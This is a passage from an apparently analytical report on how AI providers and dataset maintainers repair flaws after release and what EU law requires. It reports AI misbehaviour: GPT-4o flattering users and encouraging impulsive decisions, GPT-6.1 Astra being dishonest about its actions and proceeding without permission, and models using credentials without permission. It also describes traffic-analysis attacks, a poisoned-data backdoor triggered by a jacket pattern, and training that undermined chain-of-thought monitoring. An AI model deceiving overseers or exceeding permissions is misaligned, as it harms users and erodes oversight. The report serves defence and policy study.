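McDonald and Bar Or scored each classifier by its average precision across all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that were about money laundering, and recall is the share of money-laundering conversations that the classifier flagged. Perfect detection scores 100%, and random guessing would score about 46%, because nearly half the conversations were about money laundering. The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models. They give the threshold for those 17 as 98%,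 but their results table lists only 13 models at 98% or higher.

Real conversations about money laundering are much rarer. The researchers estimated that if there were only one for every 10,000 others, an eavesdropper could still catch 20% of them on 17 models without a single false alarm. This estimate is fragile. Even if all 11,716 unrelated questions had been in the test, one false alarm among them would have reduced the precision to

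$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 10{,}000/11{,}716} \approx 19\%$$

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had protections in place in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft's Azure in October. Other providers declined to act or did not reply. According to Microsoft's announcement, *Whisper Leak* (2025), OpenAI added random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed reply, in a field called "obfuscation". Azure copied this, and Mistral added a similar field called "p".

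On Azure's GPT-4o mini, padding lowered the classifier's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%. Padding hides the length of each token, but the pauses and the total amount of text still give clues. Microsoft nevertheless no longer considers the attack a practical risk, and an earlier result gives this view some support. In the main experiment, before Azure added padding, the classifier scored 93.4% on the same model. At that level, if one conversation in 10,000 was on the target topic, an eavesdropper trying to catch a tenth of those conversations would have had about 42 false alarms for every correct one. A government that only wanted a list of people to watch might accept that many false alarms.

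The alternatives did about as well as padding on GPT-4o mini. Sending five tokens at a time, which makes the text appear in larger chunks, reduced the score from 98.2% to 94.8%, though it worked much better on most other models tested. Adding fake messages reduced the score from 98.1% to 93.3% and usually doubled or tripled the traffic. Padding adds less overhead, and OpenAI's *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, a page of programming documentation, describes the amount as small. Padding is on by default, but customers who trust their network can turn it off.

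*NetEcho* (October 2025) describes a more serious leak. Its system recovered about 70% of the information in conversations with medical and legal applications, despite the padding and other defences that providers were using. The tests covered only those two kinds of application, so the figure may not hold for open-ended chat.

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) identified from encrypted traffic which of ten models had written a reply (97.7% accuracy) and which of six kinds of request the user had sent (76.7%). They ran the models themselves and used only 60 different prompts, so their figures don't measure how well commercial providers' padding works.

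### What the three fixes have in common

| Leak | Main change | What customers lost | What remained possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model width and final layer | Limits on combining logit bias with log probabilities | Probabilities for tokens of their choice | The same attack with more requests |
| Other customers' prompts | Separate caches for each organisation | Savings from text that a stranger had already sent | Leaks within an organisation or through a relay |
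| Topic of a conversation | Random padding in streamed replies | A little bandwidth | Less reliable guesses from timing and total size |

In each case, a provider could protect all its direct customers at once. Of the three changes, only separate caches are a patch, because they remove the cause of a leak, though only between organisations. The other two changes are mitigations.

People who run their own inference servers have to make such changes themselves, for instance with vLLM's cache salts. Relays can also undo a provider's changes, as OpenRouter's shared accounts did.

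Central changes can also break customers' programs, as OpenAI's change to log probabilities did. An opt-out can prevent this, but it is safe only if the customer who opts out bears the risk. A company that turns off padding mainly exposes its own users' conversations, so OpenAI can reasonably leave that choice to the company. But any customer could use logit bias together with log probabilities to extract OpenAI's secrets, so letting customers opt out of that restriction would have defeated its purpose.

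## Case reports: datasets and models repaired after release

Repairing data or weights usually takes more work than changing an API, and developers sometimes decide the repair is not worth the cost, as OpenAI did with GPT-3 in 2020.

### Test questions in GPT-3's training data

Developers compare language models by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. If the questions also appear in the training text, a model may memorise the answers and score higher than it would on unseen questions. OpenAI therefore searched GPT-3's training text for any run of 13 words that also appeared in a benchmark, and deleted each match and some surrounding text.

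A bug made this filter fail on long documents such as books, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. The researchers found the bug while studying how much test material was in the training data. They wrote that retraining the model on a corrected dataset was "infeasible" because of the cost.

The usual figure for that cost is $4.6 million, which Lohn and Hoffman took from a June 2020 article by Chuan Li of Lambda, a company that supplies computers for machine learning. The figure did not come from OpenAI, whose own cost may have been different.

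Instead of retraining GPT-3, the researchers measured how much each benchmark overlapped with the training data and concluded that the model was "relatively insensitive to contamination". Leaving the bug unfixed was defensible because it made some test scores less trustworthy but gave an attacker nothing to exploit. Not retraining would be much harder to justify if the training records had planted a backdoor in the model.

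Six years later, test material was still getting into training data. OpenAI stopped using a well-known programming benchmark for this reason and recommended a different one (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Replacing a test is far cheaper than retraining a model, but it helps only when the problem is the measurement.

### LAION-5B: cleaning the dataset

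LAION-5B is a list of more than 5.8 billion links to images on the web, with captions. LAION, a non-profit, published it for research, but companies also used it. The developers of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen have disclosed training on parts of it, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025).

In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that the list included links to images of child sexual abuse. Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, compared the images with databases of known abuse material, and used classifiers and searches for similar images to find new cases. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* put the number of suspected images at more than 3,000. Thiel counted working links to confirmed or likely abuse material for 1,008 of them.

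LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December. It had heard about the findings from Bloomberg only a day before Stanford published them, and complained that researchers should tell the organisation responsible before the press, as they normally do with software flaws. The complaint is reasonable, although a private warning could not have removed the copies other people already had.

The repair took eight months. In early 2023, LAION had computed a digital fingerprint of every image to detect whether anyone replaced the images behind its links, which is one way to poison a web dataset. For the repair, it compared those fingerprints with about 16 million fingerprints of known abuse images, supplied by child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada, and with a list from Thiel. This let LAION find matches without anyone there opening an image. There were 2,861 matches but only 2,236 different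 links, presumably because some images were on more than one list.

LAION (2024) removed all 2,236 links, including Stanford's 1,008, and released Re-LAION-5B on 30 August 2024. The removed links made up about one in 2.6 million of the original entries. LAION describes 2,236 as an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead, but the limit covers only images that the partner organisations knew about in July 2024. Fingerprints cannot match images that nobody has reported, and Thiel's study had found some unreported images.

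Unlike most software patches, the correction was difficult to publish, because a list of the removed links would have been a directory of illegal images. LAION had also removed about 65 million other entries that its filters rated as very likely to be unsafe, so anyone with an old copy can delete everything missing from the new version without learning which few entries led to abuse material.

### LAION-5B: old copies and trained models

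Cleaning the official dataset did not change existing copies. LAION asked everyone who had a copy to delete or clean it, but could not force them to. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that open datasets are hard to clean when no central authority hosts the actual images. Stanford also reported the links to child-protection organisations so that websites would take the images down. Taking an image down prevents new downloads, even by someone using the old list of links, but does not remove copies people have already saved.

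Models trained on the dataset were harder to correct than the dataset itself. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that the company Runway had trained on part of LAION-5B, stayed on Hugging Face until the day before LAION released the clean dataset. People had downloaded it more than six million times in the previous month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024).

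Its authors had been asking companies why the model was still available, and thought their questions had led to its removal. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway instead called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained. Another site, Civitai, still offered the model and hundreds of others derived from it. Civitai told IEEE Spectrum that it did not know what data the model was trained on, and would remove it only if there was evidence of misuse.

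Thiel praised the new dataset and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". The Stanford report also recommended ways to alter existing models. Unlearning is one possible method, but a developer cannot alter copies on other people's computers.

Retraining on a dataset without the 2,236 links might not have been enough either. In a case study published by Partnership on AI (2024), the child-safety organisation Thorn said Stable Diffusion 1.5 was unusually dangerous because its training data contained abuse material and also combined sexual images of adults with ordinary images of children. LAION released a second, stricter version of the dataset without most of the sexual images, which partly addresses the problem of combining the two.

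It is hard to say how many models still carry the effects of the old data. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024) gives the example of PLIP, a non-generative model that used LAION-5B, and notes that models built on several other withdrawn datasets also remain online. Developers have since become more cautious about disclosing their training data, as *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) points out, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a current image generator was trained on LAION's data.

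### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The fault came from OpenAI's own changes, not from an attack. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week at the time.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, feedback from users had convinced the company that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced the problem while engineers prepared a better fix. On Monday it began returning all users to the previous version, a process it spread over about 24 hours to keep the service stable.

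OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May 2025 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believed that the new signal, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

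The combined update scored well on OpenAI's standard test sets, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of other users. The group seemed to like the new version, but this was weak evidence because the reactions included thumbs-up ratings, which had also helped to train the model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

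Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and said that problems such as deception or a bad personality could now block a release even when the metrics were good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce small updates along with their known limitations.

The rollback was quick because OpenAI still had a good earlier version, but it also removed, at least temporarily, any improvements the update had made. A developer whose pretraining data turns out to be bad may have no clean version to return to, since every later version starts from the same base model.

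### Cases from 2026

A smaller fault spread through several OpenAI models before anyone traced it. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175% more often than before. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes the fault to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which a reward signal had favoured metaphors about such creatures. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", a rate per answer about 78 times that of all other answers.

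The habit then appeared in ordinary answers too. OpenAI had used some of the models' own answers as examples in later fine-tuning, so a reward meant for one personality affected the training data for all of them. In March 2026 the company retired the personality. It also removed the reward and filtered the training data for creature words, which took some judgement because most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

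OpenAI started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so the repair came too late for that model. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, telling the model to avoid goblins, and published a command that lets users remove the instruction. The fault was harmless, but a dangerous one could spread in the same way. A search for models trained on bad data therefore has to include those still in training.

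Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a more serious training error. Developers can read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but this works less well if training has rewarded reasoning that looks good. While training Claude Mythos, Anthropic accidentally exposed about 8% of the model's reasoning to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, smaller error of the same kind had already affected Opus 4.6, and Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its process after finding that one.

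In September 2026, OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model had become worse in two respects. It was not always honest about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The decision is consistent with the company's promise after the GPT-4o rollback to treat deception as a reason to block a release.

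None of these companies blamed deliberate poisoning. The cases show how developers handle their own mistakes, and are only indirect evidence of how they would handle an attacker trying to hide the fault.

### Staged release and regression testing

In a staged release, a provider gives a new version to a small share of users first and expands it only if nothing goes wrong. This limits the harm from a fault, but a small trial can easily miss a rare one. If a fault appears in one conversation in 10,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ conversations is

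$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^n$$

which is about 10% for 1,000 conversations and over 99% for 50,000. Somebody also has to recognise the fault when it appears. Sycophancy was common enough to show up in OpenAI's A/B test, but the measures counted it as success.

Regression testing means running old tests on a new version to check that whatever used to work still does. Because a model's answers vary, a small fall in its score may be chance. Suppose the old version solves 80% of $n$ programming tasks. If the two versions are equally good and their results are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of

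$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{n}}$$

With 500 tasks the standard deviation is 2.5 percentage points, so a fall of 3 points would not be surprising. The developer would need about 1,400 tasks for a 3-point fall to be two standard deviations.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how three faulty changes got past the company's tests in the spring of 2026. All three were in the software around the model, although some users thought the model itself had become worse.

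| Change to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool | Released | Reversed or fixed | Days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less reasoning by default, for faster replies | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions; a bug made this happen repeatedly | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| An instruction to write shorter answers | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic had tested the instruction for weeks without seeing a problem. When it later ran a broader set of tests, one showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the instruction immediately. The bug in the second change appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, a condition few tests would reproduce. Anthropic now plans broader tests and gradual releases for risky changes. It also plans "soak periods", in which a change runs for some time before the rollout continues, which should help catch faults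 that are slow to appear.

### Why a customer may not receive the fix

A program that uses a hosted model has to name the model in its requests. Some names refer to whichever version is newest, while others always refer to the same one. Choosing a fixed version is called version pinning. A company may pin the version it tested its product with so that an update cannot suddenly change the product's behaviour, but it will then miss any repair that exists only in newer weights.

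| Where the repair is | Customer using the newest version | Customer pinned to an old version | Someone running a downloaded copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New weights | Receives it automatically | Has to change version | Has to download the new weights |
| Provider's inference server | Receives it automatically | Receives it if the old version runs on the same software | Has to update their own server |
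| Provider's filters | Receives it automatically | Receives it if the provider filters the old version too | Does not receive it |
| System prompt of the provider's own chat service | Has to write a similar prompt | Has to write a similar prompt | Has to write a similar prompt |

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its new Claude models handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. It dealt with this largely by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service, and left the training fix for future models. A company that builds a counselling product on the API writes its own system prompt, so it would have to notice the problem and add similar instructions itself.

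Customers who pin a model version still receive changes to the software that serves it. For 56.5 hours in August 2025, a faulty update to Anthropic's serving software made Claude Opus 4.1 give worse answers to some requests, as Willison recounts. Customers who had pinned that model were exposed to the fault, then received the rollback without having to do anything.

Ordinary software projects often release the same security patch for several old versions. A model developer would have to retrain or edit each old version separately, and customers would need to test the result almost as carefully as a new model. Changing the weights without changing the version number would defeat the purpose of pinning a version. The developer can instead announce the fault and set a date for retiring the old version. This gives customers time to test a replacement, but leaves them with the faulty model until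 they switch.

### Repairs that outsiders do not see

Case reports cannot show how often such repairs work, because companies choose which repairs to describe. A provider can change a hosted model's weights and later restore them without telling the public, just as it can with server fixes. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance, and admitted that it had described the changes in too little detail in its release notes. If the update had made the model only slightly worse, the public might never have learned of the problem.

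The published cases are also skewed towards faults that users can notice. User complaints exposed both the flattery and the problems with Claude Code, although Anthropic at first found it hard to tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. A backdoor with a rare trigger would probably produce no complaints.

The companies' explanations are also hard to check. Outsiders can confirm that ChatGPT became less flattering after the rollback, but they cannot examine the reward signals that OpenAI blamed. In September 2026 the company introduced a formal process for investigating and reporting its models' misbehaviour, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission* (2026). The process covers behaviour that OpenAI considers unexpected or concerning, so the company still decides what to disclose.

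## Legal texts: what European Union law requires

In the cases described so far, companies mostly decided for themselves which flaws to repair, how quickly, and what to tell the public. Two European Union laws restrict these decisions. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU, including rules on flaws found after the sale. The AI Act adds requirements for AI systems in sensitive uses and for the general-purpose models behind many products. The rules on repair were mostly written for ordinary code, so applying them to a trained model takes some interpretation.

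### Who the Cyber Resilience Act covers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. It binds businesses that supply such products in the EU, wherever they are based. Most duties fall on the manufacturer, which is whoever makes the product, or has it made, and markets it under their own name. A company that sells a camera under its own brand counts as the manufacturer even if another company built it. A free product can also be covered if the supplier makes money from it in another way, such as by selling other services through it.

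The Act excludes medical devices, vehicles and certified aviation products, which have their own rules, and products made only for defence or national security.

Many of the flawed inference servers described earlier are open source. The Act does not cover open-source software that its makers do not monetise, or people who only contribute code to somebody else's project. A foundation that gives lasting support to a project meant for commercial use may count as an "open-source software steward", which has lighter duties and pays no fines. But a company that builds an open-source inference server into a product it sells must deal with that server's flaws. If it finds one, it must tell the maintainers, repair its own product and share any fix it has written.

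### How manufacturers have to repair flaws

Part II of the Act's Annex I contains the duties most relevant to patching. A manufacturer must keep a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the product's components that covers at least the top-level dependencies. It must also test the product's security regularly, publish a contact address for reporting flaws, and have a policy for handling those reports.

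The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to remedy vulnerabilities "without delay", according to the risk they pose, but sets no number of days. Security updates must be free unless a business customer has agreed otherwise for a tailor-made product. They must also come with a message explaining what users should do.

The manufacturer has to supply security updates separately from new features where technically feasible, so that users can get the security fix without accepting the new features. The vLLM release that fixed the picture flaw contained 558 changes. A manufacturer that shipped a fix in such a release would have to show why it could not separate the fix from the new features.

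Once an update is available, the manufacturer has to publish a description of the flaw, its severity and the affected product. It may delay publication until users have had a chance to install the update, but only in justified cases where publishing sooner would do more harm than good. The 15 weeks between vLLM's fix and the article that drew attention to it would be hard to justify on that ground alone.

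These duties last for a support period that reflects how long people will use the product. The minimum is five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. Each security update must remain available for at least ten years after its release, or for the rest of the support period if that is longer. If a manufacturer releases substantially modified versions of its software, it may repair only the newest, provided that users of older versions can switch without paying for the software or for new equipment. This would suit a developer that prefers moving customers to a new model over repairing several old ones.

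Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. The repair duties cover products placed on the market before that date only if somebody substantially modifies them afterwards. Fines for breaching the main duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A separate directive on defective products lets people claim compensation from a manufacturer if a lack of security updates harms them, even if the manufacturer was not at fault. Member States have to apply these rules to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

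### Reporting since September 2026

The Cyber Resilience Act does not yet apply in full, but since 11 September 2026 it has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, including those in products on the market before the Act.

| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
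| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available | Within one month after the fuller notification |

The reports go through a single online platform to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users. Very small and small companies face no fine for missing the 24-hour deadline, but the later deadlines apply to them in full.

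A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration on their own machine is not enough. Severe incidents include those that put malicious code into a product or its users' systems.

There is little public evidence yet on how the reporting duty works in practice. *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), an article from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, reports one early problem. The platform opened on time, but its form for exploited vulnerabilities had no field for when the manufacturer became aware of the flaw, which is when the reporting period begins. ENISA has left that field for a later release. The European Commission considers a manufacturer aware once an initial assessment has given it a reasonable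 degree of certainty. For now, manufacturers need their own records to prove they reported on time.

This could matter a great deal for AI models, because engineers can often confirm a coding error by reading the code, but they may need days of testing to tell a backdoor in a model from an ordinary mistake. A company that wanted more time could keep calling its assessment unfinished, and nobody reading the form could tell that it was stalling.

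### The AI Act and data poisoning

The AI Act (2024) deals with poisoning more directly. Its Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. These include systems used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants, and systems that are safety components of some regulated products, such as lifts.

Providers must protect these systems against outsiders who try to change how they behave. Where appropriate, they need measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks, including data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with a pretrained component that the provider builds on) and adversarial examples (inputs designed to make the model err). The duty to respond to and resolve attacks implies some repair after release, but Article 15 does not specify a method or a maximum attack success rate.

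These rules do not apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed them from August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

A high-risk system on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit before that date can keep selling the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

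Providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chat services, have had separate duties since 2 August 2025. They have to document the models and publish a summary of the training content. These summaries could help outsiders find out which models were trained on a dataset that later turns out to be bad.

Providers of the most powerful models, presumed to be those trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, also have to test them against attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the models themselves. A dangerous backdoor could be a risk they have to reduce, although the Act does not expressly require them to issue patches. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes an accompanying voluntary code of practice with measures providers can take to comply.

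A high-risk AI system that is also a product with digital elements satisfies the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act if the product and the manufacturer's repair processes meet the security requirements in Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act. The manufacturer's declaration of conformity must also show the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The Digital Omnibus has now copied this rule from the Cyber Resilience Act into the AI Act.

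A manufacturer that uses this shortcut should still consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks in its risk assessment for the system, according to a recital, one of the numbered explanations at the start of the Cyber Resilience Act. The shortcut does not cover accuracy and robustness, which the manufacturer still has to prove under the AI Act. No equivalent rule applies in the other direction, so meeting Article 15 of the AI Act does not in itself satisfy the Cyber Resilience Act.

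### Which documents bind

Several of the documents that companies consult are not law.

| Document | Date | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber Resilience Act | October 2024 | Binds companies directly |
| AI Act, as amended by the Digital Omnibus | June 2024 and July 2026 | Binds companies directly |
| NIS2 Directive | December 2022 | Binds Member States, whose own laws bind companies |
| Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act | 27 July 2026 | Not binding |
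| ENISA's two papers on handling vulnerabilities | July 2026 | Not binding |
| Commission action plan on cybersecurity and AI | 7 July 2026 | Not binding |

Recitals are part of the two acts and help courts interpret them, but they do not create duties of their own.

Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret these laws authoritatively, but the Commission's guidance has practical weight. In its summary *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the law firm Jones Day expects the authorities that check products to look to the guidance for a consistent reading of the rules. ENISA's papers give practical advice on handling vulnerabilities as AI helps attackers find them faster. The law firm Freshfields describes the July documents as a policy signal that creates no new duties.

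The Commission is also preparing guidance on how the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act fit together. It tentatively aimed to adopt the guidance by the end of the year, according to the minutes of its *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026), held in June. The retraining questions below therefore depend mainly on the wording of the two acts.

### A camera with a backdoor

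Suppose a company sells an internet-connected home security camera under its own name. A classifier inside the camera sounds an alarm when it detects a person. To train the classifier, the company bought a set of labelled pictures. Somebody had poisoned the set by adding pictures of people in jackets with a certain printed pattern, labelled "no person". A burglar who wears the pattern can walk past the camera without setting off the alarm. The cameras went on sale in 2028, when the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full, and the company discovers the poisoning that same year.

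The Act clearly covers the camera. It lists home security cameras among its "important" products, which need a stricter check before sale. If the classifier ran on the company's own server and the camera could not raise the alarm without it, the Act would treat that server as part of the product, as a "remote data processing solution".

The backdoor is very probably a vulnerability under the Act, which defines one as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. The definition is not limited to code, so it covers flaws in the camera's weights as well as in its program. The recital on high-risk AI also gives data poisoning as an example of "AI specific vulnerabilities". However, no article mentions backdoored weights, so treating the backdoor as a vulnerability is an interpretation, though a strong one.

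The definition does not depend on how the flaw arose either. If the labellers had mislabelled people in yellow raincoats by accident, and a burglar could use this error to get past the camera, it would also be a vulnerability.

A narrower term applies to further camera sales. The company may not place a product on the market with a *known exploitable* vulnerability, meaning one that an adversary could use effectively in practical conditions. A pattern that worked only in a digitally edited picture might not qualify, but one that works on a real jacket would. These requirements apply to each unit, so the company cannot keep supplying new cameras with the old weights once it knows about the backdoor. It did not break this rule by selling the earlier cameras before it knew, though an authority could still ask whether its risk assessment had considered poisoned data.

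The company must report the backdoor only if there is reliable evidence that a criminal has used it. If its own tester found the flaw, reporting is voluntary. Suppose instead police show the company a video of a burglar in the patterned jacket, and its engineers confirm the cause at noon on Tuesday. On the Commission's reading, the company must send the early warning by noon on Wednesday and the fuller notification by noon on Friday.

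On Thursday, the company releases a temporary setting that sounds the alarm at any movement. This mitigation starts the 14-day period for the final report, since under the text the period runs from a "corrective or mitigating" measure. If retraining takes a month, the company has to submit the final report before it has a patch.

The Act is less clear on whether the company could keep the temporary setting instead of fixing the flaw. It mostly requires manufacturers to "remediate" vulnerabilities, but its rule on distributing updates refers to flaws that are "fixed or mitigated". A setting that triggers the alarm whenever a cat passes might be acceptable for a month, but probably not for five years.

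### Is retraining a security update?

The company removes the poisoned pictures and retrains the classifier. Every weight may change, and the new classifier may give slightly different answers even for pictures unrelated to jackets.

The Act does not define a security update, but its recitals describe one as designed to lower the cybersecurity risk. Such an update may change a product's functions or performance if lowering that risk is its only purpose. According to the recitals, it usually involves "only minor adjustments of the source code", which does not describe retraining. But "usually" allows exceptions, and the passage gives more importance to an update's purpose than to its size. Retraining to remove the backdoor is therefore better read as a security update, even if it changes the camera's behaviour in many small ways.

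The answer changes if the company also teaches the new classifier to recognise parcels. Separate updates seem technically feasible, because the company could first retrain the old classifier without the poisoned pictures and later release a version that recognises parcels. The company might argue that they are not feasible because nobody can split one set of weights into a part that removes the backdoor and a part that recognises parcels. This argument is weak, since training twice avoids the need to split the weights, and the extra cost does not make it technically impossible. That cost would be modest for a small camera classifier but could be enormous for a large language model, and the Act does not make clear whether cost alone could ever justify combining the updates.

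Supplying new weights also may not remove the vulnerability. The earlier experiments showed that a retrained model can keep its backdoor if the developer missed some of the poisoned records. The company therefore has to test the new classifier with the pattern before it calls the flaw fixed.

The Act also requires that the camera can be reset to its original state. Restoring the original weights would bring back the backdoor, so the sensible solution is to reset the owner's settings and data but keep the repaired weights, although the text does not cover this.

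The company must describe the flaw when it discloses it publicly, but the text does not expressly require it to print the pattern. Leaving the pattern out seems wise, since some owners will not have installed the update. Updates must install automatically by default where appropriate, as would normally be the case for a home camera, but owners may turn this off.

### Is retraining a substantial modification?

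A substantial modification is a change made after a product goes on the market that affects its compliance with the Act's security requirements, or that changes the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed it. After such a change, the company may have to put the product through a new conformity assessment. For an important product such as this camera, an outside body may have to carry out the assessment.

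Removing a backdoor affects compliance by improving it. Under the article alone, almost any useful repair could therefore be a substantial modification. According to a recital, however, an update designed to reduce cybersecurity risk is not a substantial modification if it leaves the product's intended purpose unchanged. The retrained classifier still detects people, so it should normally need no new assessment.

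A new purpose, such as recognising particular faces, could change this, as could a higher risk or a new kind of hazard. Retraining can introduce weaknesses that the old weights did not have, so the company would need to test the security of both versions to show that the risk had fallen. It could also plan for retraining in its original risk assessment, because under the recitals it matters whether the manufacturer foresaw the change.

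Industry had worried about this part of the Act. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, asked for changes to the Commission's draft guidance. It welcomed the final version in *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* for reducing the risk that routine security fixes would trigger disproportionate work. The coalition has an interest in light rules, but its view is consistent with the recital.

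Whether retraining counts as a substantial modification matters more for cameras sold before 11 December 2027. The company has to report an exploited backdoor in these cameras, but the Act doesn't require it to repair the backdoor unless somebody substantially modifies them after that date. If retraining counted, repairing old cameras this way would bring them under the whole Act, and a company might prefer to leave them unrepaired. This is a good practical reason to treat a genuine security repair as an ordinary update.

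Under the AI Act's own test, a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan it in its first assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk rules or alters the system's purpose. Those rules cover accuracy and the quality of training data as well as security. Retraining changes both the data and the model's errors, so a repair that involves retraining could be an ordinary update under the Cyber Resilience Act but a substantial modification under the AI Act. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the think tank CERRE, is devoted to the subject, and the Commission has to issue guidelines on it (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*).

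This second test probably does not apply to the camera. EU rules on radio equipment cover wireless cameras and can require an outside check, which can help make an AI component high-risk. But the Digital Omnibus excludes products that need this check only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. A home camera that only distinguishes people from cats is therefore unlikely to be high-risk, but one that identifies strangers in the street by their faces probably would be from December 2027.

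### Does the component list cover datasets?

The list must cover components "included in the software elements" of the product. The Act defines a component as software or hardware, and software as computer code. The company used the bought pictures to train the classifier, but the camera does not contain them. On the natural reading, the list does not have to mention them.

The classifier's weights are inside the camera, but a file of numbers is not obviously computer code. A manufacturer could list the classifier as one component that includes both its program and its weights. This would be more useful, but the text does not make clear whether it is required.

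The definition of these lists leaves out datasets, although there is a reasonable argument for including them. At its June meeting, the European Commission confirmed that the lists serve only for handling vulnerabilities under the Act. A company that learns of a poisoned dataset needs to know which of its products use models trained on it, and a list of programs does not show this. Even for ordinary software, manufacturers are unsure how much to include. Digital Watch's *ENISA finds Cyber Resilience Act driving SBOM adoption across industries* reports that organisations would benefit from a clearer definition of a complete list.

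The same definition limits the company's duties toward its supplier. The company must report a flaw in a bought component to whoever makes or maintains that component. If a dataset is not a component, this duty does not apply, and the seller of the pictures has no duty under the Act to correct them or warn its other customers, who may have trained the same backdoor into their own products. The company can still warn the seller, and demand in its contract that the seller pass on such warnings.

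The AI Act partly fills this gap for high-risk systems, whose technical documentation must describe the training datasets, including where they came from and how the provider obtained, labelled and cleaned them. A provider with good records could trace a poisoned dataset to every high-risk system that used it, but the Act doesn't require such records for an ordinary home camera.

### The same classifier behind an API

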